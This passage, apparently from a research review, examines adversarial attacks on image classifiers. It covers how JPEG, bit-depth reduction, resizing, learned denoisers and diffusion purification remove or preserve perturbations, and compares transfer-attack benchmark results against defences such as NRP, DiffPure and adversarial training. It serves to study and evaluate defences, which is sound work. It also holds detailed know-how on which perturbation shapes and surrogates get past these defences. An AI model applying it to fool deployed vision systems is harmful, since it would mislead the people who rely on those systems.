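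The result also depends on the block's original content. If the clean coefficient is 20, compression alone would round it to zero, but a 4-level attack raises it to about 37, which rounds to 50. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) notes that blurring and JPEG compression can strengthen an attack.

Real perturbations spread over all 64 patterns. If an attacker moved each pixel up or down by ε at random, every coefficient would vary with a standard deviation of ε. The finest pattern's coefficient would almost never reach the cut-off of 25 at ε = 4, but would pass it about 12% of the time at ε = 16. In the smoother patterns, where the table's steps are as small as 5, some of the perturbation gets through even at ε = 4. These figures are only a rough guide, because an attacker's signs are not random.

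JPEG affects colour shifts much as it affects brightness shifts. The quantisation step for the block average in the standard colour table is 9, so a uniform shift of 10 levels in a colour channel remains almost unchanged. Fine colour patterns lose more because the encoder halves the colour resolution before quantisation.

Some attacks are so small that saving the image would undo them, because saving rounds colour values to whole numbers. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tests models that label every pixel of a scene instead of the whole image. Changes of at most a quarter of a pixel level, which rounding would usually remove, still lowered every model's score by at least 9%. Arnab and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that JPEG helps against small perturbations, since it loses fine detail and also rounds the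 final pixel values.

### Bit depth, resizing and padding

Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few allowed levels. With 4 bits per value, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Values of 100 and 104 both round to 102, so a change from 100 to 104 disappears. A change from 100 to 116 survives because 116 rounds to 119.

The operation processes each value separately, so it treats smooth and fine changes the same way. The uniform shift of 10 that survived JPEG disappears at this pixel, because 110 also becomes 102. At a pixel that starts at 105, however, the same shift changes the output from 102 to 119. Across an area with varied values, about 10 in every 17 pixels change this way, so the average shift is still about 10 levels.

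Resizing replaces pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Halving an image by averaging each 2 by 2 square cancels a checkerboard of plus and minus 16 levels but leaves a uniform shift of 10 levels unchanged. A common defence applies the same random resizing and padding that input-diversity attacks use. This also shifts the picture relative to the network's filters.

This change of scale can matter more than the loss of detail. Arnab and colleagues used an iterative attack with a budget of 8 levels on a segmentation network that processes images at several resolutions. An attack made at full resolution left the network with 15.5% of its clean-image score at that resolution, but 96.9% at half resolution. Lost detail could explain the higher score at half resolution. However, an attack made at half resolution left 18.0% of the score at half resolution and 100.0% at full resolution.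 Enlarging an image discards little or no detail, so this attack probably failed at full resolution because the network responds differently to the same pattern at another size.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested bit-depth reduction, random resizing and padding, and pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. These defences generally did little against norm-bounded transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255, although they had worked in earlier tests against much smaller perturbations. We would expect this from the rounding arithmetic above.

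### Learned denoisers

A learned denoiser can remove patterns that no fixed rule describes, but which patterns it removes depends on its training examples. The High-level representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) learns by comparing a classifier's features or outputs for the denoised image with those for the original, unattacked image. Comparing only pixels could miss a faint remnant of the perturbation that grows as it passes through the classifier.

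Naseer and colleagues trained their Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) on 25,000 photographs without using class labels. For each training image, an attack algorithm adds random noise and then alters the image, within an L-infinity budget, to move its features as far as possible from those of the clean version. The features come from a fixed VGG network, an older type of convolutional classifier. The purifier learns to reverse the damage by minimising

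$$0.005\, L_{\text{critic}} + 0.01\, L_{\text{pixel}} + L_{\text{feature}} .$$

The feature term is the average difference between the VGG features of the purified and clean images. Training did not reach a useful result without it. The pixel term is the Euclidean distance between the two images and encourages smoothness. The critic term comes from another network, which is trained to distinguish purified images from clean ones, and it encourages the purifier to restore fine texture.

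Image-restoration networks often have a direct connection from input to output, so they only need to learn the correction. Naseer and colleagues left this connection out because it could carry the adversarial pattern to the output.

### Adding noise and then removing it

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses a diffusion model that has never encountered an adversarial example. The defender first mixes the attacked image *x*ₐ with random Gaussian noise *n*:

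$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\; n .$$

Time *t* runs from 0, where the image has no noise, to 1, where it is almost all noise. The defender then runs the diffusion model backwards from *t*\* to 0, adding a little fresh noise at each denoising step, and passes the result to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues set *t*\* to 0.15, or 150 backward steps, for ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, they used 0.1 against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255 and 0.075 against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5.

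With the usual noise schedule for such models, *t*\* = 0.15 gives the image a weight of about 0.89 and the noise a weight of about 0.46. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 66 pixel levels, much larger than a perturbation of 4 or 16 levels.

Broad features survive because noise averages out over large areas. Over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the averaged noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 levels, so a 10-level shift in brightness remains obvious. Natural images have much less energy in fine detail than in broad shapes, so the noise hides the detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with detail typical of its training images.

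Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. The proof covers any kind of change, including recolouring, but it does not show how much noise is needed to remove a particular change. Enough noise also destroys the picture's content.

A further theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image *x*. With high probability,

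$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|x_a - x\| + (\text{terms that grow with } t^*) .$$

This bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it limits the damage purification can do but doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of the perturbation.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, adding more noise by raising *t*\* steadily lowered accuracy on clean images, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The best *t*\* was 0.15 for an attack that bends shapes, but 0.1 or less for the norm-bounded attacks. Nie and colleagues also say that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

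Later purifiers add guidance to the denoising. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes two, GDMP and MimicDiffusion. MimicDiffusion is meant to follow the path that a clean image would have taken. Guidance that keeps the output close to the attacked image would presumably preserve a large colour change too.

Randomised smoothing also adds Gaussian noise, but it combines the classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. The basic method does not rebuild the image, though some versions denoise each copy before classifying it.

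Learned compression also rebuilds an image, using a trained encoder and decoder. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off as in DiffPure: the distortion must be strong enough to remove the adversarial noise without destroying the content.

Räber and colleagues argue that realistic output improves robustness independently of how much the decoder distorts the image. A realistic decoder avoids the artefacts that JPEG leaves, which can confuse a classifier, and it replaces lost texture with plausible new texture, such as leaves on a tree. They tested this only against L-infinity attacks. A well-made semantic example may already look like a natural photograph, and requiring realistic output would then not push the decoder to undo the attack.

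### How far smoothness predicts survival

Most of these operations fit the hypothesis that smooth, large-scale changes survive because defences remove either fine detail or noise that is unlikely in natural images. If so, colour changes should survive best and plain I-FGSM worst. Translation-invariant attacks and trained generators should do better than I-FGSM within the same budget.

This would not favour every semantic attack. The texture attack tAdv does not limit how much pixels can change, but much of what it adds is fine detail, which blurring or purification could remove.

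For 100 images, Shaar and colleagues subtracted the clean version from the adversarial one and measured how much of the difference varied slowly across the image (low frequencies) and how much varied quickly (high frequencies). LTA, their latent-space attack, concentrated more of its energy in low frequencies than any attack they compared it with. It also got past HGD, NRP and DiffPure more often, as the hypothesis predicts.

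However, LTA's changes were also large, so the comparison does not isolate smoothness. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures in decibels how close two images are, with lower values for larger differences. If no colour value moves by more than 16/255, PSNR cannot fall below

$$20 \log_{10}\!\left(\tfrac{255}{16}\right) \approx 24.05 \text{ dB} .$$

LTA's average PSNR with a ResNet-50 surrogate was 22.26 dB, or a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels. The soft budget therefore allowed larger changes than a strict one would have, and larger changes are harder to remove at any frequency.

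The autoencoder's own errors also account for part of that difference, and so for part of the measured spectrum. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already gives 25.98 dB, or a change of about 13 levels.

The results for NRP count against the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues found it very effective against smooth perturbations, including those from a trained generator called CDA, but much less effective against the fine-grained perturbations from momentum and input-diversity attacks. DiffPure showed the opposite pattern and failed to clean the CDA images.

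They attribute this to the defences overfitting, with each removing perturbations that resemble those used to build it. They call NRP's training perturbations "semantic", but these distorted network features within an L-infinity budget rather than editing colour or objects. NRP's success is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a large recolouring.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DiffPure's weakness to its use of high-frequency Gaussian noise. This noise is actually equally strong at all frequencies, but it mainly obscures fine detail because natural images have little energy at high frequencies. The conclusion therefore still holds for smooth perturbations.

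The findings on NRP conflict, since LTA's perturbations are smooth but NRP did not stop most of them. One possible reason is that CDA stays strictly within 16/255 and adds similar patterns to every image, which a purifier could learn to recognise. LTA makes larger changes that follow the objects in each image. Neither result separates the effect of these differences from the effect of frequency, so smoothness alone does not reliably predict what a trained purifier will remove.

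The hypothesis also fails for operations that discard colour. A common greyscale conversion computes brightness as 0.299 times red, plus 0.587 times green, plus 0.114 times blue. Raising red by 20 levels and lowering green by 10.2 leaves brightness unchanged to within rounding, so the conversion erases the change, however smooth it is. A colour attack that also alters brightness would partly survive. A fine 4-level speckle in brightness is fully preserved, which is the reverse of what happens under JPEG.

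Arnab and colleagues tested four random operations on a segmentation network's input: greyscale conversion, JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 100, blurring, and shifts to each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. All four made the network more robust to an iterative norm-bounded attack made without knowledge of them, and none changed its score on clean images by more than about 2%.

They conclude that JPEG is one of many operations that alter a network's response, with no special power to restore natural images. Such alterations change the classification of an adversarial example more easily than that of a clean image. Loss of high frequencies cannot explain why greyscale conversion and random colour shifts helped, since greyscale conversion keeps most fine brightness detail and colour shifts add noise.

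The loss of fine detail may still explain part of JPEG's effect. JPEG and blurring, which remove fine detail, gave substantial protection, while greyscale conversion gave less. Defences probably work both by erasing fine detail and by disturbing a delicate response, and these mechanisms would affect semantic attacks differently. A smooth recolouring should survive the loss of fine detail, but disturbing the response could still make it fail if the attacker has pushed the image only just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

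### Why examples fool other models

A perturbation that survives processing intact can still fail to fool a model it was not made for. Researchers give several explanations for why some adversarial examples transfer.

Models trained on similar data may rely on similar image features, so disrupting those features should fool many of the models. The middle layers of a network tend to hold more general features than the last layer, which is tied to one model's classes. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks on middle-layer features transferred best and that attacks on the last layer transferred much worse.

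In a small experiment, Naseer and colleagues made adversarial examples on one Inception network and tested them on another. With more I-FGSM steps, the examples distorted the features less and fooled the second network less often. Adding momentum maintained the distortion.

This explanation predicts that norm-bounded attacks transfer better when they use their perturbation budget to change general features. It predicts that semantic attacks transfer well when they change a colour or texture that many models use, and poorly when the models recognise the object mainly by its shape. It also predicts some false successes, like the lime turned yellow, because people also rely on some of these features.

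Making an adversarial example resembles training a model. The image is optimised instead of the weights, the surrogate supplies the training signal, and an unseen target model serves as the test. Extra steps can therefore overfit the image to the surrogate and hurt transfer. Zhao and colleagues found this even for momentum-based attacks, which converged within about ten steps.

If this account is right, attacks that adjust fewer numbers should have less need for averaging and random transformations. Norm-bounded attacks should need them most and Natural Color Fool much less, with diffusion attacks in between.

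The tests of LTA support this only in part. Its transfer kept improving as the number of steps rose from 50 to 200, with no sign of overfitting. Random transformations seem to add little to transfer, although Shaar and colleagues call them its main driver. Optimising the latent without them succeeded 96.8% of the time on average, and adding them raised this only to 98.1%.

Smoothing the latent reduced the success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%. This is some evidence against the view that smoother changes transfer better, although smoothing also made the changes smaller.

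A surrogate model is smooth if its output changes gradually as the image changes; the term does not describe how the perturbation looks. If the surrogate's loss is erratic, the perturbation directions it gives may work only on that model. Attackers can make a surrogate smoother by training it adversarially, stopping ordinary training early, or using smoother activation functions.

This should help norm-bounded attacks most because they depend on the surrogate's gradient at every pixel. Diffusion attacks also use that gradient, so they should benefit somewhat. ColorFool should benefit much less because it tries random colours without using a gradient.

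The evidence for this is mixed. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, adversarial examples made simply by using an adversarially trained surrogate transferred poorly to ordinary models, sometimes worse than the baseline. The researchers suggest that such a surrogate represents images differently from its targets.

Yet among the altered surrogates they compared, the one that transferred best to DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, was also the least accurate, and its outputs were the least similar to the target's. A good surrogate evidently doesn't have to behave like the target on clean images, which also complicates the shared-features account.

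A larger change to an image may be more likely to alter any model's output. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, among attacks with the same L-infinity limit, those with larger L2 norms tend to transfer better. Semantic attacks usually have much larger L2 norms, so they could transfer better for this reason even if the models did not particularly rely on colour and texture.

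## Benchmarks that run many norm-bounded attacks under one protocol

Papers that propose an attack use their own surrogate, images, step counts and rival methods, so their success rates are hard to compare. Two large benchmarks remove much of that variation for norm-bounded attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks against nine defences on 5,000 images. An expanded version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adds two targets, PubDef, a defence built specifically against transfer attacks, and Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. In 2026, Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 attacks and evaluated them in one framework. Both benchmarks use an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and generate most of their adversarial examples on ResNet-50.

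### Success rates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and ran untargeted attacks for ten steps. Their eight standard models are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The five defences are an adversarially trained classifier, randomised smoothing and the purifiers HGD, NRP and DiffPure. The table gives success rates in per cent for selected attacks.

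| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Repeated gradient steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| TIM | Blurs the gradient (translation-invariant) | 97.8 | 57.9 | 15.3 | 41.7 | 25.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
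| DIM | Random resizing and padding (input diversity) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| GRA | Averages gradients over nearby images | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| MEF | Seeks flat regions of the loss | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 99.5 | 95.1 | 63.2 | 48.6 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 42.1 |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the surrogate first | 94.3 | 96.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
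| CDTP | Trained generator | 97.1 | 99.2 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 94.8 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| DiffAttack | Searches a diffusion model's latent space | 92.3 | 51.3 | 30.7 | 45.7 | 39.0 | 59.2 | 34.3 |

With the same budget, GRA succeeds about six times as often as I-FGSM on ViT and nearly five times as often against DiffPure. I-FGSM is therefore a very weak baseline for semantic attacks, and even MI-FGSM is well behind the current norm-bounded methods.

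Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based attacks published after VMI-FGSM, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, transferred less well than it did. They attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Small gaps in Wang and colleagues' tables mean little, because with 1,000 images, the choice of images alone can move a success rate near 50% by about three percentage points either way.

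The reported averages also include the surrogate. I-FGSM averages 27.7% over all 13 models and defences, but about 21.7% without the surrogate, ResNet-50. This inflates the averages of attacks that overfit to the surrogate. The problem is greater for attacks on an ensemble of four surrogates, because four of the 13 columns are then not transfer results.

The success rates against the adversarially trained classifier need a different correction. They vary little with attack strength: I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and MEF, which is far stronger on every undefended target, scores only 47.6%. Much of that 39.7% is probably ordinary error, because the success rate includes images the classifier would have mislabelled without any attack.

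The expanded benchmark from Zhao and colleagues shows the same thing more precisely because it reports accuracy on clean images. One adversarially trained model, AT, misclassified 22.2% of clean images, and plain PGD had a success rate of 22.1% against it. All but one of the 23 attacks had success rates between 21.7% and 26.0%. A second adversarially trained model, FD, had a clean error rate of 18.6%, and PGD's success rate against it was also 18.6%. At this budget, transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates had almost no effect on either model.

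A third model, AT2, was adversarially trained with the L2 norm. All but one of the attacks succeeded against it 61.2% to 73.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute its weakness to the mismatch between the L2 norm and the attacks' L-infinity norm. But this narrow range looks more like ordinary classification error, and would be easier to explain if AT2's clean accuracy were much lower than the 77.0% in the table.

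### Targeted attacks and one suspect row

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten. The L2T attack made VGG-16 output the chosen label for 80.5% of images and ViT for 41.5%. Its success rate was 2.9% against DiffPure, 2.7% against NRP, 0.2% against the adversarially trained classifier, and zero against randomised smoothing.

Other targeted attacks also did poorly. Excluding the OPS attack, none succeeded more than 0.4% of the time against randomised smoothing or the adversarially trained classifier, and none beat L2T against DiffPure. Success rates against NRP were 3.5% or lower, except for one ensemble attack that reached 18.1%. HGD was a much weaker defence, and L2T produced its target label against it 86.8% of the time.

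The targeted results for OPS, which computes gradients using both random transformations and random perturbations, don't fit this pattern. They are listed as 45.2% against the adversarially trained classifier and 39.1% against DiffPure, but only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. Wang and colleagues write that all the attacks in that comparison had limited effect against defences.

The targeted success rates reported for OPS against five defences look like untargeted rates. They are 45.2% against adversarial training, 70.0% against HGD, 36.3% against randomised smoothing, 48.8% against NRP and 39.1% against DiffPure. DEM, a variant of input diversity, has untargeted rates of 45.5%, 74.8%, 36.0%, 59.3% and 35.6% against the same defences. The OPS tests may have counted any wrong label as a success. Until someone confirms that the OPS figures are targeted rates, they are poor evidence that targeted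 attacks can survive these defences. OPS's untargeted results, including 90.6% on ViT and 88.9% against DiffPure, are also far ahead of most others and deserve independent replication.

### Better ideas or more computation

Averaging the gradient over more altered copies of the image generally improves transfer but takes more computation, so an attack can appear better merely because it uses more copies than the attacks it is compared with. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues implemented each attack with only its core technique and compared similar attacks at equal settings. They ran momentum-based attacks for 10 steps and the other iterative attacks for 50, to avoid stopping too early or overfitting.

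Zhao and colleagues compared attacks using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. VT, which averages over noisy copies, succeeded 68.62% of the time with 20 copies, while input diversity succeeded 65.38% of the time with one copy and 76.46% with 20. When all attacks used the same number of copies, input diversity beat all four later attacks of the same type that they tested.

To explain this, they measured how much each transformation changed the surrogate's score for its top label. Random resizing and padding changed it by 0.23, translation by 0.0017, and the other methods by less or in the opposite direction. They attribute the better transfer to the greater diversity. Diversity probably contributes, but a larger score change didn't always come with better transfer. Scaling pixel values changed the score more than adding noise did, yet the noise-based attack transferred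 better to all four undefended targets in the main tests.

The 2026 benchmark supports the general point about copies. DEM, which applies input diversity to several resized copies, averaged 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DIM and 56.6% for Admix, the newest of the five attacks in the earlier comparison. But some later transformations that Wang and colleagues tested beat DEM, including L2T at 76.4% and DeCoWA, which warps the image, at 74.4%. Some of that lead may come from extra computation, since they note that many recent attacks gain transferability by computing more gradients. The claim that input diversity beats its successors therefore applies only to attacks up to about 2021.

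### Preprocessing in front of the attacker's own model

In the expanded tests by Zhao and colleagues, plain PGD still succeeded on 100.0% of images after either bit-depth reduction or pixel deflection, and on 98.2% after random resizing and padding. Across all the attacks, no preprocessing defence reduced the success rate below 77%.

Yet PGD succeeded on only 79.6% of images against an undefended DenseNet-121 and 21.2% against an undefended ViT. Preprocessing is very unlikely to have helped the attack that much, so the classifier behind it was almost certainly ResNet-50, the model used to make the adversarial examples.

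If the defences were tested on the attacker's own surrogate, these tests measure whether a perturbation survives preprocessing, but not whether it transfers. They show that a perturbation of 16/255 can survive preprocessing and still fool the surrogate, usually with plenty of margin. An example that only just fools an unseen model has less margin, and the same resizing might defeat it. The benchmark then doesn't test transfer and preprocessing together, which is the case a website operator would care about.

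The purifiers raise the same problem. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, PGD got past HGD 84.5% of the time, again more often than it fooled any undefended unseen model. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM got past HGD only 5.9% of the time, although it is nearly the same attack as PGD and has the same budget. A different classifier behind the purifier could easily explain most of this gap.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that changing the architecture may be more useful than adding a defence, since simply using ViT as the target ranked about fourth against the nine defences. This comparison is hard to interpret if the attacker had the weights of the model that many of the defences protected but had never seen ViT. Moving to ViT would also help less against an attacker who guessed the change and used a transformer as the surrogate.

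### Does the contrast between DiffPure and NRP hold up?

The earlier finding that NRP removes smooth perturbations while DiffPure removes fine-grained ones comes largely from tests of trained generators. All five generators tested by Zhao and colleagues got past DiffPure more often than NRP. CDA is the clearest case, getting past DiffPure 62.0% of the time and NRP 3.9%. Input diversity, whose perturbations are finer, got past DiffPure 16.1% of the time and NRP 81.4%.

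These data strongly support the NRP half of the contrast. Three of the generators had success rates of 2.0% to 3.9% against NRP, below the classifier's 9.8% error rate on purified clean images, so the classifier did better on purified attack images than on purified clean ones. This fits the explanation that NRP overfitted to its training perturbations, because a purifier that always acts as if such a pattern were present could damage clean images.

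The results against DiffPure are less consistent. GAP, an early generator attack, scored only 16.8%, barely more than input diversity, and BIA, a later one, scored 20.0%. CDA scored 62.0%, more than 20 percentage points above the next-best generator attack. The general claim that DiffPure cannot purify smooth perturbations therefore depends heavily on CDA and on an attack that used an adversarially trained surrogate.

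Wang and colleagues tested two of the same generators as Zhao and colleagues, but they call CDA "CDTP" and GAPF "LTP". The table compares success rates, in per cent, for similar attacks in the two benchmarks.

| Attack | NRP, earlier benchmark | DiffPure, earlier benchmark | NRP, 2026 benchmark | DiffPure, 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD / I-FGSM | 78.9 | 13.1 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | 49.4 | 21.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
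| Input diversity | 81.4 | 16.1 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| CDA / CDTP | 3.9 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| GAPF / LTP | 14.3 | 28.9 | 69.8 | 26.0 |

The 2026 results contradict the finding on NRP. CDTP and LTP got past NRP about 70% of the time, more often than I-FGSM, momentum or input diversity did. Of the five trained generators in that benchmark, only DSVA got past DiffPure more often than it got past NRP (46.9% against 15.3%).

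In Zhao and colleagues' tests, CDA's patterns were so repetitive that the attacked model labelled nearly all of the images "harp". This repetition can't explain why NRP removed the patterns in one benchmark but not in the other.

The set-ups probably differed in an important way, such as the classifier behind NRP, how the purifier ran or which trained version of each generator the researchers used. The classifier may matter because, when Wang and colleagues attacked VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 together instead of ResNet-50 alone, the basic attack's success rose from 58.5% to 93.8% against NRP, but only from 13.3% to 20.6% against DiffPure. The model behind NRP may have been one of the added surrogates or very similar to one.

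DiffPure's weakness to smooth changes has better support, and the best evidence comes from TIM rather than the generators. TIM is MI-FGSM with a blurred gradient, so the two attacks differ mainly in the smoothness of the perturbation. In the 2026 tests, both fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time, and they did almost equally well on ViT. TIM succeeded more often than MI-FGSM against DiffPure (32.3% versus 13.3%), as the arithmetic of adding noise predicts, while the difference against NRP was under two percentage points.

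Smoothness didn't improve transfer in general. TIM did worse than MI-FGSM on three of the four transformers, including Swin, where it scored 19.0% compared with 28.1% for MI-FGSM. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of the translation attack that did only slightly better than PGD against DiffPure, at 16.1% compared with 13.1%. They used five transformed copies per step, so the attack may have averaged over shifted images instead of blurring the gradient, which would make the perturbation less smooth.

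Attacks can also get past DiffPure by means other than smoothness. GRA and MEF both exceeded 40% against it in the 2026 benchmark, similar to or better than most of the generators. These attacks average gradients around the current image or seek flat regions of the loss, which might help the example tolerate more disturbance.

Zhao and colleagues' claim that DiffPure gives a false sense of security goes further than their evidence. The benchmark's budget is 16/255, four times the 4/255 for which Nie and colleagues set DiffPure's noise level on ImageNet. Failure against much larger perturbations doesn't refute the original result, though Zhao and colleagues report consistent patterns at 8/255.

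### The surrogate can matter more than the attack

Most of the results above come from an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better, so testing only with undefended surrogates understates the threat. The earlier benchmark by Zhao and colleagues provides a check on this claim because it includes two variants of RFA, an attack that makes its examples on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The label RFA2 matches AT2, their name for the L2-trained defence, which suggests that the RFA2 surrogate was also trained with the L2 norm.

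| Target | PGD, ordinary surrogate | RFA2 | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 99.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 68.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 89.2 | 81.1 |
| ViT | 21.2 | 63.1 | 73.3 |
| NRP | 78.9 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| DiffPure | 13.1 | 43.8 | 69.4 |
| AT (adversarially trained) | 22.1 | 24.8 | 62.0 |

RFA did slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, the two targets that PGD fooled most often. It did much better on the harder targets, succeeding more than three times as often as PGD on ViT and five times as often against DiffPure. The poor transfer that Zhao and colleagues describe for robust surrogates therefore applies to only some ordinary models.

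RFA was also the only attack that substantially damaged AT and FD. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its surrogate, which leads the attack to distort robust features, the ones that adversarially trained targets also rely on. The surrogate was trained with a norm bound twice as large as the one for AT and FD, which may have helped. A test with ordinary surrogates would have badly misled an operator who relies on adversarial training, because PGD would have appeared harmless while RFA caused errors on 62.0% of images.

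RFA2 transferred better than PGD to all four undefended targets but improved little on it against AT. Its surrogate seems to have stayed close to an ordinary one, since in a separate analysis the RFA surrogate with the matching transfer rate kept 96.4% accuracy. The best level of surrogate robustness may therefore depend on the target, with moderate robustness working better against ordinary convolutional networks and greater robustness working better against adversarially trained ones.

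Both variants did worse than PGD against NRP, which fits the view that they add smoother perturbations. Results for NRP again differ in the 2026 benchmark, where DRA got past it 86.4% of the time. DRA fine-tunes its surrogate so that the model's gradients better match how images of each class are distributed.

DRA's other results also support varying the surrogate. Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM as the default base for attacks of this type, so MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50 is the natural baseline. Over this baseline, DRA raised success from 14.5% to 75.3% on ViT, from 13.3% to 75.3% against DiffPure and from 27.4% to 85.7% against randomised smoothing. DRA isn't adversarial training, so these results don't directly confirm the claim about robust surrogates, but they suggest that using an undefended, unmodified surrogate makes several defences look stronger than they are.

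Likewise, a semantic attack with a robust surrogate could outperform I-FGSM with an ordinary one because of the difference in surrogates rather than the changes to colour or content.

### What carries over to semantic attacks

These benchmarks provide only indirect evidence about semantic attacks. Nearly all of their attacks share one norm and one large budget, and none in the main tables recolours an image or edits a named attribute. Even among norm-bounded attacks with equal L-infinity limits, Zhao and colleagues found that almost all were more perceptible than PGD.

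DiffAttack is the closest to a semantic attack in the 2026 tables. It did better than MI-FGSM on ViT (30.7% against 14.5%) and DiffPure (34.3% against 13.3%), but worse on VGG-16. GRA, a norm-bounded attack, beat it on every unseen model and defence. Wang and colleagues say that DiffAttack gives up some transfer to make its changes less visible. If they clipped its output to the benchmark's pixel budget, that could also have weakened it. This single result for an older diffusion attack gives no reason to assume that semantic attacks transfer better than the best norm-bounded ones.

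The benchmarks contain a wide range of perturbation shapes within the shared budget. Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image. It was right 60.43% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing, and it recognised every generator attack. Comparing these shapes can show the effect of smoothness on a perturbation's survival against a defence, as TIM's results against DiffPure do, but not what happens when a smooth change is several times larger than 16/255 or follows the boundaries of an object.

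Results against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial target, give a little more reason to take generators seriously. Four of the five generators succeeded between 80% and 94% of the time, compared with 55% for PGD and 65% for input diversity. Zhao and colleagues caution that the service uses a different set of labels, so these rates aren't comparable with those for the ImageNet models. The ranking suggests that broad, repeating patterns can transfer well beyond models trained on the same data, but they don't preserve a natural appearance as a semantic attack is supposed to.

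Neither benchmark tests JPEG compression as a defence. One tests bit-depth reduction, pixel deflection, and random resizing and padding, while the 2026 study tests no simple preprocessing. Their results therefore do not show how much JPEG would reduce the success of the strongest norm-bounded attacks on an unseen model, or whether it would weaken a semantic attack less.

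## Experiments that test semantic attacks on unseen models and defences

The two large benchmarks contain almost no semantic attacks, so most of the evidence comes from the papers that introduced those attacks. These results call for caution because the testers usually designed the attack that performed best. Most of these papers also compare a new semantic attack only with older semantic ones. The three sets of tests that include norm-bounded attacks as well are the most informative.

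### Recolouring and texture against compression and smoothing

In the earliest of the three experiments, Bhattad and colleagues took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, from ten dissimilar ImageNet classes, and used that network to make targeted examples with their recolouring attack, cAdv, and their texture attack, tAdv. For comparison, they also ran an early iterative gradient attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest pixel change that works. The table gives success rates in per cent after JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, or smoothing over small windows of pixels. The cluster count is the number of colour groups from which cAdv takes true-colour hints, so more clusters mean more realistic colours.

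| Attack | JPEG, quality 75 | 4-bit colour | 5-bit colour | 2 × 2 smoothing | 3 × 3 smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient | 12.7 | 28.6 | 86.7 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 11.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| cAdv, 1 cluster | 52.3 | 47.8 | 76.2 | 36.3 | 50.5 |
| cAdv, 4 clusters | 42.6 | 38.4 | 69.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
| cAdv, 8 clusters | 38.2 | 36.6 | 67.1 | 31.7 | 37.7 |
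| tAdv | 32.9 | 62.8 | 89.7 | 54.9 | 38.9 |

The preprocessing appears to have been applied to the inputs of ResNet-50 itself, so these rates measure how often the attacks survive preprocessing rather than how often they transfer to other models. It is also unclear whether any wrong label or only the target label counted as a success.

Against JPEG, cAdv did three to four times as well as the gradient attack. But the gradient attack beat every version of cAdv at 5-bit colour and matched the four-cluster version under 2 × 2 smoothing. The smoothing result is surprising, since smoothing should leave a broad recolouring almost intact. The four-cluster attack fooled the undefended network 99.8% of the time, and the mildest smoothing removed about two thirds of those successes.

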